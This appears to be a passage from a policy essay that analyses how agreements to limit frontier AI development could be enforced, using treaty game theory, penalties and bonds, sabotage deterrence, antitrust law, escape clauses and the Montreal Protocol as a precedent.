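If three countries have a treaty, a fourth country would earn 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so it stays out. In general, a member of a treaty of k countries gains 200(k − 1)(k − 3) by leaving. The gain is zero for a treaty of three and positive for any larger one.

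If one of ten countries leaves, the other nine respond by each cutting 360 units instead of 400. This response is credible because they want to make it, but the leaver loses only 3,600 as a result, while it gains 16,200 by going back to the cut that suits it best.

The stable treaty of three achieves about 12 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. By the same formulas, a treaty of three would achieve 45 percent if there were five countries, and about 0.1 percent if there were 100. Different assumptions about costs and benefits can produce a stable treaty of any size. But FAO reports that when there are many countries, large treaties form only if full cooperation would improve little on what countries do anyway. With many countries, each is responsible for such a small part of the problem that its departure barely affects the others, so they have little reason to respond.

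Even when countries can punish repeatedly, a larger treaty can still bring a smaller gain from cooperation. In another of FAO's examples, a renegotiation-proof treaty can have at most 67 members. If cutting pollution becomes cheaper, countries would do more without a treaty. The maximum then rises to 102 members, but the gain from cooperation falls by more than half.

These results change the dispute between Downs and the managerialists over whether treaties need enforcement. Barrett finds that, in an important class of cases, the stable treaty has no more members even if states always keep the treaties they sign, because no norm obliges a state to sign. He also argues that a treaty able to deter withdrawal needs nothing more to deter breaches, since the worst a violator can do is behave like a non-member. This argument is less convincing for AI, because a developer that races in secret gains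 a head start that it would not get by withdrawing openly.

A broad coalition is easier to sustain because there are few frontier developers. But in Barrett's model every country's contribution adds something, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger depends only on the most capable system. A coalition without one of the leading developers might then achieve almost nothing. Members would therefore have little reason to continue after a leading developer left, so they could credibly threaten to end the agreement if one did.

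### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the parties impose one penalty on the violator and then return to the limit, so that forgiveness afterwards is part of the plan. With a detection lag of k quarters, a breach is unprofitable if the penalty F, paid on discovery, satisfies

**F ≥ (T − C)(1 − dᵏ) / [dᵏ(1 − d)].**

This is the extra profit from cheating during the lag, increased to make up for the delay before the violator is penalized. The table shows the smallest sufficient penalty in the example, before and after a capability jump that raises the temptation payoff T from 5 to 12.

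| Detection lag | Penalty if T = 5 | Penalty if T = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| 4 quarters | 9.1 | 41.0 |
| 8 quarters | 20.3 | 91.3 |

With an eight-quarter lag, the jump raises the required penalty above 60, the value of everything the developer stood to earn by complying.

**Resuming the race** is the simplest penalty, since it needs no court or treaty body. It harms every party, because all of them lose the benefits of restraint and face the added danger. That danger can stop the threat from being credible, as it did in Gan's game when the risk was high. A capability jump weakens the penalty further if the violator starts the new race well ahead.

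**Loss of access** can do less harm to the parties imposing it, depending on what they withhold. If chips are scarce, a supplier can sell the violator's share to someone else and lose little. But the violator keeps the chips it already has, so this mainly hurts a developer that still needs to expand. Closing a market harms customers who relied on the violator's product, and a capability jump makes the product harder for them to give up. If the parties exclude a violator from shared research, they lose whatever it would have contributed. That loss is greatest when the violator has just made a breakthrough, which is also when it least needs the others' results.

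Barrett observes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that trade sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them. Sanctions were credible in the Montreal Protocol mainly because its members feared that production would otherwise move to countries outside it. Banning an AI developer from a market would be similarly credible if domestic developers gained its customers. But Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy.

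To match the penalty of 9.1 in the table, a two-year exclusion would have to cost the violator about 1.35 a quarter, nearly half of what it earns by complying. After the jump, the exclusion would have to cost 6.1 a quarter, more than twice those earnings, so it would need to last much longer.

### Bonds, liability and insurance

A bond is money that a developer deposits in advance and loses if it breaks the rule. The developer bears most of the cost, and nobody has to collect from an unwilling violator. In the example, a bond of 9.1 would be enough before the jump, but it would have to be 41 afterward. A developer that saw the jump coming would refuse to top it up. The parties would therefore need to make the bond large enough from the start to outweigh the temptation they fear will come later.

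Who receives a forfeited bond affects the developers' incentives. If it goes to the other developers, they gain by enforcing the rule and won't want to grant a pardon, but they also gain from false accusations. If it goes to a charity, the developers as a group lose money on every false alarm. A 5 percent chance of wrongly losing the bond each quarter would cost a compliant developer, on average, 0.46 a quarter with the smaller bond and 2.05 with the larger. Since the limit is worth only 2 a quarter more than mutual racing, the developer would rather race than post the larger bond.

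Someone trustworthy also has to hold the bond money. A bank can do this for companies, because courts can make it honor the contract. Governments have no court above them, but they could leave assets in a country that neither side controls. A rule backed by bonds therefore depends partly on an outsider, even if the outsider only has to hold the money and follow an agreed verdict.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm that its systems cause. Injured people must pay to go to court, and the developer pays only if harm occurs and they can prove the cause. A developer may therefore exceed a training limit for years without paying anything. Liability also deters catastrophes less than smaller accidents, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth 1 trillion dollars runs a 1 percent risk of causing 10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is 100 billion dollars, but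 the company expects to pay at most 10 billion. This gap would widen with a more capable system that could do more damage.

Compulsory insurance would charge the developer before any harm occurred. Insurers pay the claims, so they have a reason to inspect a developer and to raise its premium if it exceeds a limit. But they normally base premiums on past claims, and a new capability has none. After a jump in capability, they might refuse to cover the system at any price, which would stop the developer only if the law also banned uninsured training.

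### Paying for restraint

A leader could also pay others to keep a limit. Stopping the payments after a breach saves the payer money, so this penalty is easy to carry out. But Barrett finds that compensation alone barely changes how much cooperation a self-enforcing agreement can sustain. The parties still have to make sure the payer pays.

In the example, payments from the leader make compliance easier to sustain for a follower and harder for the leader. If the leader pays a follower 1 a quarter until the two start racing, the follower's threshold for compliance falls from 0.5 to 0.4, while the leader's rises to 0.667. Both would still comply with a four-quarter lag, since 0.95⁴ is 0.815, which is above both thresholds. A capability jump could end the arrangement, because the leader might no longer need the follower's cooperation.

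Parties can also make breaches less attractive. The economist Harstad studies climate agreements in which countries invest more in green technology than would otherwise be efficient, so that they would gain less from polluting. If the parties can't monitor one another perfectly, the extra investment reduces the need for long and costly punishment. Developers could similarly invest in products that don't need frontier models, and avoid building data centers that are useful only if the limit collapses.

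### Commitments that wait for rivals

A conditional commitment takes effect only when rivals make the same one. In the earlier coordination game, a firm had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would pace before pacing itself, because it lost 1 if it paced while its rival raced. A conditional commitment removes that risk, provided the firms keep their word once it takes effect. No firm has to accept a loss to punish one that refuses to sign, since the others go on racing.

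The terms must specify how many rivals have to sign. With five developers, requiring all of them to sign lets any one block the agreement, while requiring only three lets the other two benefit without signing. A capability jump by a newcomer may also make the list of required signatories outdated.

Making an agreement conditional on participation works better for starting it than for preserving it. In Barrett's ten-country example, if a treaty takes effect only when everyone joins, each country gets 20,000 by signing and 3,800 by refusing, so all of them sign. A rule ending the treaty when anyone left would prevent departures if countries expected it to be carried out. But after a departure, the remaining nine could earn 16,600 each by continuing the treaty and only 3,800 by ending it. They would renegotiate to keep it, and the country that left would get 32,600, more than the 20,000 it got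 as a member.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) combines conditional commitments with punishment. In its model, two teams race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. A safe team pays a cost each round and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and advances at 1.5. The faster team takes the prize, and teams that finish together share it. A disaster may wipe out everything an unsafe team has gained. The model has a population of 100 teams, which tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

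Without commitments, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. When that risk is below about 33 percent, the teams do better on average if they all take risks, because the extra speed is worth more than the expected loss. Above about 78 percent, safe behavior spreads without any rule. Between these levels, all the teams would do better if they all acted safely, but unsafe behavior spreads.

Han and colleagues then let teams offer to commit to safety. The commitment stands only if both teams accept it, and if one team then acts unsafely, the other can slow it down. Teams that openly refuse face no punishment, but teams that wanted a commitment respond by racing too. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to commit, keep the commitment and punish partners that break it.

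Punishment works best when it slows the punisher much less than the violator. In one case, punishment reduces the violator's speed by 1 and the punisher's by 0.3. The violator slows from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher is now faster. If both lose 1, the punisher stops while the violator still advances at 0.5, and teams that make false commitments survive in the population. If a capability jump made unsafe work more than 1.7 times as fast as safe work, the violator would stay faster even if the punisher lost only 0.3.

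Han and colleagues see another advantage in letting teams refuse. Effectively punishing every unsafe team also discourages risk-taking in low-risk races, where taking risks would benefit the teams. But the model counts only the teams' own gains and losses, so a disaster at a team that refuses to commit harms no outsider, which is a poor assumption for frontier AI. The model also has no long delay in detecting cheating, so cheats are punished before they can finish the race.

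### The threat of sabotage

Governments need no prior agreement to threaten to disrupt a rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a version of this idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defended it later that year. Under MAIM, a state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect others to sabotage its project, and this expectation should make it hold back.

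The case begins with the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even by defeating nuclear deterrence, and that rivals could not trust its promises. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that any state would get that far ahead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research could turn a lead of months into a decisive one.

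Rivals would also have to recognize a dangerous project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM's supporters underestimate how hard this is. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that automation advances gradually, so a state can approach the forbidden line in steps too small to justify a response. It also argues that the proposal is circular, because states would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

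Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. States could clarify the line through continuing talks. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most projections have automated research taking months or years to produce superintelligence, in reply to the objection that it might take only weeks. If those projections are too long, a vague line leaves even less time to act.

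The next premise is that states can disrupt these projects. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs large, visible data centers and a fragile supply chain, and that security at most developers is lax. MIRI's essay replies that a developer can recover from an attack by restoring saved work. In tabletop exercises known to its author, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued more slowly. *Against racing to AGI* also predicts that deterrence would slow progress rather than stop it permanently, though it says a mutual slowdown is better than a race.

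Finally, the fear of sabotage has to be strong enough to stop a state from trying. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, object that a state which halts its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. If success is worth 100 to a state and an attempt costs 5, the state will try unless sabotage has more than a 95 percent chance of stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even if the state goes ahead, because the state has to divert resources to defending the project and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. This reasonably defends sabotage as a way to buy time, but gives much weaker support to the claim that fear of sabotage would prevent the attempt.

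The saboteur risks retaliation and war, but may still want to carry out the threat to prevent its own defeat. In this respect, a threat of sabotage is more credible than a threat to restart a race that both sides would prefer to avoid. A capability jump gives the saboteur a stronger motive but less time to act, and might also improve the target's defenses. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

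Rehman and colleagues call the threat in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of a bid for total dominance, and argue that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence rather than from MAIM. They propose gradual responses, clearer communication and eventually inspections. These measures would reduce the danger, but a false alarm would still be much more serious than in Green and Porter's cartel, where it only starts a temporary price war.

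### When restraint looks like a cartel

Companies that agree to slow AI development have the same incentives as members of a cartel, even if their aim is safety. Competition (antitrust) law might therefore prohibit their agreement.

Whether an agreement is legal also affects which penalties companies can use. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce safety commitments. Barrett notes that courts can enforce cooperation between firms where it is legal, but that firms may be unable to negotiate openly where it is not. Companies in an illegal pact would have to rely on their own responses to breaches, without enforceable bonds. Secrecy would help deter breaches by making a pardon harder to negotiate, but it would also make it harder for companies to agree on what counts as a breach.

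In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by an American law firm, explains that courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, without examining their actual effects. These include agreements between competitors whose only purpose is to restrict output. Courts judge restraints that are part of a legitimate collaboration under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. The firm thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save a pacing agreement that a court treats as illegal per se.

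The antitrust risk of an agreement therefore depends on its wording and structure. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow development with joint safety research in which each company sets its own timetable. Embedded evaluators carry less risk because a company can admit them without coordinating with anyone. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues instead that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition.

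A legitimate technical collaboration can lead to an illegal restraint, as it did among European carmakers. According to Clubic, they cooperated on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. The case is not a precedent against safety limits, since the carmakers held back an improvement that would have reduced harm.

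American companies have had little official guidance on collaborations like these. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for public comments on replacement guidelines, but they had not issued any by July.

In September 2026, Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that those talks seem to concern safety cooperation rather than an agreement to slow down. By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress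 and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Officials have been more receptive to safety cooperation than to an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offering to meet with any frontier developer that has a concern. Companies can also ask the department to review a proposed collaboration in advance. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

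Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have a narrower proposal in Congress, which Asianet Newsable reports would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. This could help companies detect a danger, but as described it wouldn't let them agree on a limit. A limit enacted by Congress would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement with their rivals.

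### Who gains from a slower race

Critics fear that an antitrust exemption would protect the companies asking for it. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, who objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules. According to Clubic, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the request a pretext for building a cartel. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers share the concern about large companies.

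The criticism is serious because profits from weaker competition would give each company more to lose by cheating, making a limit easier to sustain. Barriers to new companies also help sustain the limit, since fewer outsiders can undercut the agreement. A company might therefore sincerely want a safety limit and also benefit from terms that protect its position.

Which companies a rule protects depends on its details. A ceiling on the most capable models restricts the leaders first and lets smaller companies catch up. Expensive tests for every new model burden newcomers more. AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market. An exemption could reduce this risk by covering only a defined ceiling, expiring on a fixed date, and leaving decisions about rivals' models to an independent body. It could also forbid the companies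 from discussing prices or customers, since they don't need to coordinate on either to limit a training run.

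## Rules that adapt to new capabilities

Limits on AI include numbers, such as a ceiling or the size of a bond, that are chosen to suit current technology. As the technology improves, complying may require giving up so much that somebody breaks the rule, or the rule may become so easy to satisfy that it restrains nobody. A fixed ceiling on training compute, for example, restrains developers less each year as training methods improve. The parties can try to avoid both failures by agreeing to revise the numbers later, but a developer that wants to race can then do so legally by getting the ceiling raised.

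Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what each side must do in every possible situation. Nobody foresees some situations, others would take too long to describe, and in others no outsider could verify what had happened. Oliver Hart, Sanford Grossman and John Moore developed the idea that what matters in such a contract is who has the right to decide in situations the text doesn't cover. Suppose a limit covers training runs, and a developer finds that an old model becomes far more capable if it computes for a few hours before answering. The developer will probably argue that the limit doesn't cover this, and its rivals will probably disagree. If two companies had this dispute over an ordinary contract, a court could settle it. The parties to a self-enforcing agreement have to choose a procedure themselves, and each must still prefer to comply after a decision goes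 against it.

### Paying to suspend an obligation

An escape clause lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation without breaking the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains why almost all trade agreements have one. Governments sign without knowing how hard their industries will later press for protection. In a bad year, a government may be unable to resist the pressure even though it wants the agreement to continue. Under a grim trigger, that one violation would end the agreement for good. With an escape clause, the government raises its trade barrier, accepts a penalty that everyone can see, and goes back to complying the next year. The other governments tolerate this because they may need the clause themselves.

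An example with two AI developers and invented payoffs illustrates the idea. Each firm earns 3 a quarter while both keep a limit. Racing for a quarter always lowers the rival's payoff by 4. It raises the racing firm's payoff by 2 in an ordinary quarter, but by 12 in one quarter in ten, when a new technique makes a large training run especially profitable. These windfalls come to each firm independently, and the discount factor is 0.9. A firm may suspend the limit for a quarter if it pays its rival a fee. If it races without paying, both firms race forever.

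With a fee of 4, a firm keeps the limit in an ordinary quarter, because keeping it means giving up 2, which is less than the fee. In a windfall quarter, the firm would give up 12 by keeping the limit, so it pays the fee and races. Racing without paying would save the firm 4 but end the agreement, whose future is worth 16.2 more to it than permanent racing.

| Fee for suspending the limit | What the firms do | Value to each firm |
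|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both suspend the limit every quarter | 20.0 |
| 4 | Each suspends it in one quarter out of ten | 38.0 |
| 20 | Nobody pays, and the first windfall ends the agreement | 26.6 |

A fee of 1 is less than the ordinary gain from racing, so both firms always pay it. The payments cancel out, and each firm earns what it would with no limit. With a fee of 20, a firm with a windfall can either obey and give up 12, or race and end the agreement. Even if both firms always obeyed, the agreement's future would be worth only 9 more than permanent racing, so the firm races. The agreement lasts about five quarters on average.

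Any fee between 2 and 12 would produce the same behavior here, because the gain from racing takes only two values. A fee of 4 has the advantage of equaling the harm to the rival, so a firm suspends the limit only when it gains more than its rival loses. If racing also endangers people outside the agreement, the fee should be higher.

The clause also reduces how patient the firms must be. Without it, they would keep the limit in every quarter only if their discount factor were at least 0.92. With a fee of 4, 0.69 is enough. Rosendorff and Milner state that an escape clause can sustain cooperation at any discount factor if the penalty is low enough, but they count a party that pays to escape as cooperating. Very impatient firms in the example would accept only a fee below 2 and would then pay it every quarter, so the agreement would not restrain them.

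An institution that runs an escape clause needs no power to punish. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the institution only confirms that a party has paid, and the other parties respond if it has not. No one has to verify that the party needed to escape. This matters because governments know more than their partners about the pressure they are under, as *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) assumes. A developer likewise knows more than its rivals about its latest results, but it reveals something about those results when it pays 4 to race.

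Trade law shows that when a rule has more than one exception, people tend to use the less demanding one. A government that uses the main escape clause of the world trade rules must compensate the exporters it harms or face equivalent retaliation. If it instead accuses foreign firms of dumping, which means selling at unfairly low prices, it can protect the same industry without compensating anyone. American industries began 92 escape clause cases between 1975 and 1990, and only 13 industries received relief from imports. Between 1994 and 1999 they filed 77 dumping petitions, about twice as many a year. If an AI limit penalized suspensions but exempted safety research without penalty, developers would have a strong reason to describe their work as safety research.

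Escape clauses fit AI less well than trade for two reasons. First, a government can remove a tariff after a year, but a developer that suspends a limit keeps the model it trained. Paying a fee doesn't undo its lead, so the clause would also have to make the developer pause development until the others caught up. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT arms control agreements had no escape clause. This may be partly because a weapon built during a suspension has lasting effects. Second, a fixed fee can become too small. If every payoff in the example tripled, the ordinary gain from racing would be 6, and both firms would pay the fee of 4 every quarter. The parties could prevent this by setting the fee as a share of each developer's revenue.

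### Agreements that expire

States can also handle uncertainty by signing an agreement for a few years and then renegotiating. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), she reports that the typical agreement has a finite duration, as do just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of economic ones. The average agreement also allows withdrawal but has no escape clause. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) finds that states use finite durations more when they are less certain about the future.

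Koremenos argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) that an end date can make an agreement more credible. Her main case is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota in order to raise and stabilize the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, but African producers, whose output was growing fast, did not want to accept small shares forever. A limited term settled the dispute, because each country could gain by keeping the agreement until it expired and then bargain over a new one. The exporters changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in 1983.

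In Koremenos's view, the coffee agreements also required more change in behavior from their members than the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date. For AI, the coffee case suggests that a developer or country that expects to grow would sign a three-year limit on computing power more readily than a permanent one.

A known end date can also destroy compliance, as the earlier reasoning about a last quarter showed, unless the parties think renewal is likely enough. In the base example, the payoffs are 3 for mutual compliance, 5 for cheating and 1 for mutual racing, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a detection lag of four quarters. If the agreement runs for three years at a time, and the parties renew it with a fixed probability when nobody has cheated, the temptation to cheat is greatest four quarters before the end of a term. A party that starts cheating then gets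 the higher payoff for the rest of the term and loses only the chance of renewal. Compliance is still worthwhile if that chance is at least 39 percent.

How often states should renegotiate depends on how much they can learn in between. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, argue that states reopen investment treaties when they learn what their commitments entail. This favors a short-term first agreement on AI, since nobody has experience with one. But Koremenos argues in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* that random variation in outcomes is a reason to renegotiate less often. One surprising benchmark result might be weak evidence of who gains from a limit, and a review every few months would mostly produce arguments about such results.

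### Revising a rule without losing its members

Constitutions face the same problem over a longer period, since no outside power enforces them and their drafters can't foresee the shocks they will meet. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast, 2013) examines why some survive and concludes that democracy in the United States was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery. According to *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015), to survive, a constitution must lower the stakes of politics, give citizens focal points for resisting violations, and adapt over time.

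People who lose a vote have less reason to fight the result when the stakes are low, and a constitution can lower the stakes by limiting what the winners may do. The same applies to a vote on revising an AI limit. In the base example with a four-quarter lag, a developer would break the limit if a revision cut its compliance payoff from 3 to 1.7. The revision procedure therefore has to keep a majority from imposing a loss that large, for example by capping how far any single vote can move the limit.

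The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, went too far in protecting the losers by requiring every state to approve an amendment. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) recounts that Congress asked in 1781 for a 5 percent duty on imports to back foreign loans, and that Rhode Island effectively blocked it. The Constitution of 1787 made amendment easier and let ordinary legislation deal with most new problems.

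Mittal and colleagues give a more useful test than unanimity. Every party able to disrupt the system must judge itself better off under the new bargain than by disrupting it. For an AI limit, those parties are the few developers and governments at the frontier. A country with no advanced AI industry could not disrupt the limit, so giving it a veto would not make the limit more stable, though the country might have a strong moral claim to be heard.

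The compromises over slavery show how such a bargain can hold for decades and then fail. From the 1790s, Americans kept the number of free and slave states equal, which gave the South enough votes in the Senate to block any national law against slavery. The balance lasted until California joined as a free state in 1850. It required the North and South to grow in parallel, and three of the four crises before and during the Civil War came when one side might outgrow the other. A limit that guaranteed two AI powers equal computing capacity would come under similar strain if one could build much faster. The bargain also kept the peace among those who made it at the expense of the people they enslaved, so a rule's stability alone is not evidence that the rule is good.

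### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have repeatedly tightened the 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* as science and technology advanced. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and solvents, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The protocol originally required developed countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the century. Developing countries had ten more years. Like the conditional commitments described earlier, the protocol took effect only once at least 11 parties with two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it.

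The Montreal Protocol's trade measures made staying outside expensive. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later refrigerators and other products containing them. They also had to stop exporting CFCs to those countries. As more countries joined, those outside would lose customers and suppliers. Barrett argues that members would really impose these bans because they feared production would otherwise move abroad. That reason applied to every member with a chemical industry.

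Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten controls on substances it already covers without negotiating a new treaty. Panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. A member then proposes an adjustment at least six months before a meeting. The members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, subject to safeguards for large groups of members that have changed over time. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the provision that makes the decision binding on all members, normally from six months after the official notice. Adding a new substance takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

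The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), agreed in London in June and in force from the following March, replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. Some changes were very small. For example, the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered one figure in the formula for a group of substitute chemicals from 3.1 to 2.8.

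A member could not easily use this procedure to escape the controls. It needed a large majority to loosen a control, and voting against a tighter one did not exempt it. If it wanted to keep using a banned chemical for an essential purpose, such as asthma inhalers, the other members had to agree. It could withdraw, but only after four years of obligations and with a year's notice, and the trade bans would then apply to it.

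Cheaper substitutes made these strict rules easier to accept. Chemical companies developed replacements for CFCs in refrigeration, and some electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. Developed countries also paid into a fund that covered the extra costs of poorer ones. How much the treaty caused these changes is unclear. Downs and colleagues pointed out that many early cuts would have happened anyway, and later tightening followed the supply of substitutes. But companies had more reason to develop substitutes once they expected a ban, so the treaty probably sped up their development, and the new substitutes in turn made it easier to tighten the treaty.

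AI resembles the ozone problem in one helpful way. A few companies made most CFCs, and a few companies train frontier models. Negotiators could also copy the adjustment procedure almost word for word. The other conditions are harder to meet:

- *Trade.* Customs officers can stop a refrigerator at the border, but people can use a foreign model over the internet or download its weights. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to a controlled chemical, since they are physical and few companies make them.
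- *Measurement.* The protocol adds up different chemicals by how much ozone each destroys. Developers have no comparable unit for danger. The air also reveals secret CFC production. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since about 2012, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions then fell. A hidden training run leaves nothing of the kind in the atmosphere.
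- *Substitutes.* A new refrigerant keeps food just as cold. A less capable AI model doesn't do the same work as a frontier model, except in narrow uses.
- *Gains from cheating.* American officials estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if it acted alone, and no country could have used CFCs to dominate another. A government may see AI very differently.
- *Time.* An adjustment takes about a year from proposal to effect. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, an AI ceiling would already have lost half its strictness by then.

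Technological progress made it cheaper to obey the Montreal Protocol, whereas better training methods make it cheaper to violate a limit on AI. A committee that applied the Protocol's procedure to AI would be tightening a limit as the temptation to break it grew.

### Investing in later compliance

The parties may be able to influence the direction of technology. In *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2019) model countries that invest in technology in each period and then decide how much to pollute. If the countries were patient enough, they could invest efficiently and still comply with the agreement. Harstad and colleagues study what countries should do when they are not patient enough.

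Their answer is to invest more in "green" technology, which replaces pollution, and less in "brown" technology, which makes pollution more profitable. For AI, products built on existing models would be green, and large clusters of chips for training new ones would be brown.

An investment that loses money by itself can therefore be worth requiring. In the base example with a four-quarter lag, the limit fails when a capability jump raises the temptation payoff to 12, because the threshold of 0.818 is just above 0.8145, the weight on the moment of discovery. Suppose each developer must spend 1 a quarter on products that earn it 0.9 while it keeps the limit and nothing while it races. Rivals can see the spending, so a developer that cheats secretly has to keep spending until it is discovered. The payoff from compliance falls to 2.9, but the temptation payoff falls to 11. The threshold becomes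 8.1/10, or 0.81, which is below 0.8145, so the limit holds. Keeping the agreement is worth far more to each developer than the 0.1 it loses each quarter on the investment.

A profitable data center can have the opposite effect and break a limit that would otherwise hold. The limit holds if the payoff from cheating is 11.5. A data center that added 1 to that payoff and 0.1 to the payoff from compliance would raise the threshold from 0.810 to 0.817, and the limit would no longer hold.

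Harstad and colleagues also find that the countries most reluctant to cooperate must invest the most in green technology or the least in brown. Keeping a country compliant is harder than getting it to join, because its gain from the agreement has to exceed what it could earn by cheating before anyone noticed. Negotiators usually ask less of reluctant countries to get them to sign. For AI, the finding would mean stricter investment terms for the developer that worries least about the danger, which is also the one most likely to walk out of the talks.

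The result they call their most controversial is that countries should invest less in adapting to pollution than would otherwise be efficient, because a country protected from the harm has less reason to care whether the agreement survives. Similarly, a government that had secured its power grid and hospitals against AI accidents might fear a race less. But few governments would leave hospitals exposed to make their promises more believable, and people would be harmed if the agreement failed anyway. Underinvesting in protection is much less attractive than building products that need no new frontier models.

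Too much green investment can also weaken an agreement. Harstad, Lancia and Russo find in *Policies and Instruments for Self-Enforcing Treaties* that when green technology is cheap, countries must limit or tax it to keep future punishment credible. A country with abundant clean energy gains little from polluting again, even to punish a violator. Developers that earned nearly everything from older models might be equally unwilling to punish a violator by restarting a race.

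### Who can change an AI rule

Five procedures could keep an AI rule up to date, and each leaves the decision with different people.

| Procedure | Who decides on a change | How fast | How a party might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold in law | A legislature, or an agency it authorizes | Months to years | Lobby for a higher number, or train below it |
| Capability trigger | Whoever runs and interprets the tests | As soon as a test shows the capability | Test late or badly |
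| Safety case | The reviewer | With each new model | Persuade or choose a lenient reviewer |
| Scheduled review | The parties, by vote | On the agreed date | Block a decision |
| Licensed private regulators | The regulators for tests, the government for goals | Possibly weeks for tests, much longer for goals | Shop for an easy regulator |

Current laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, not to cap training. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the high-impact capabilities that bring such duties. The European Commission can change the number to reflect better algorithms or hardware, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which gives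 its developer the same duties. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

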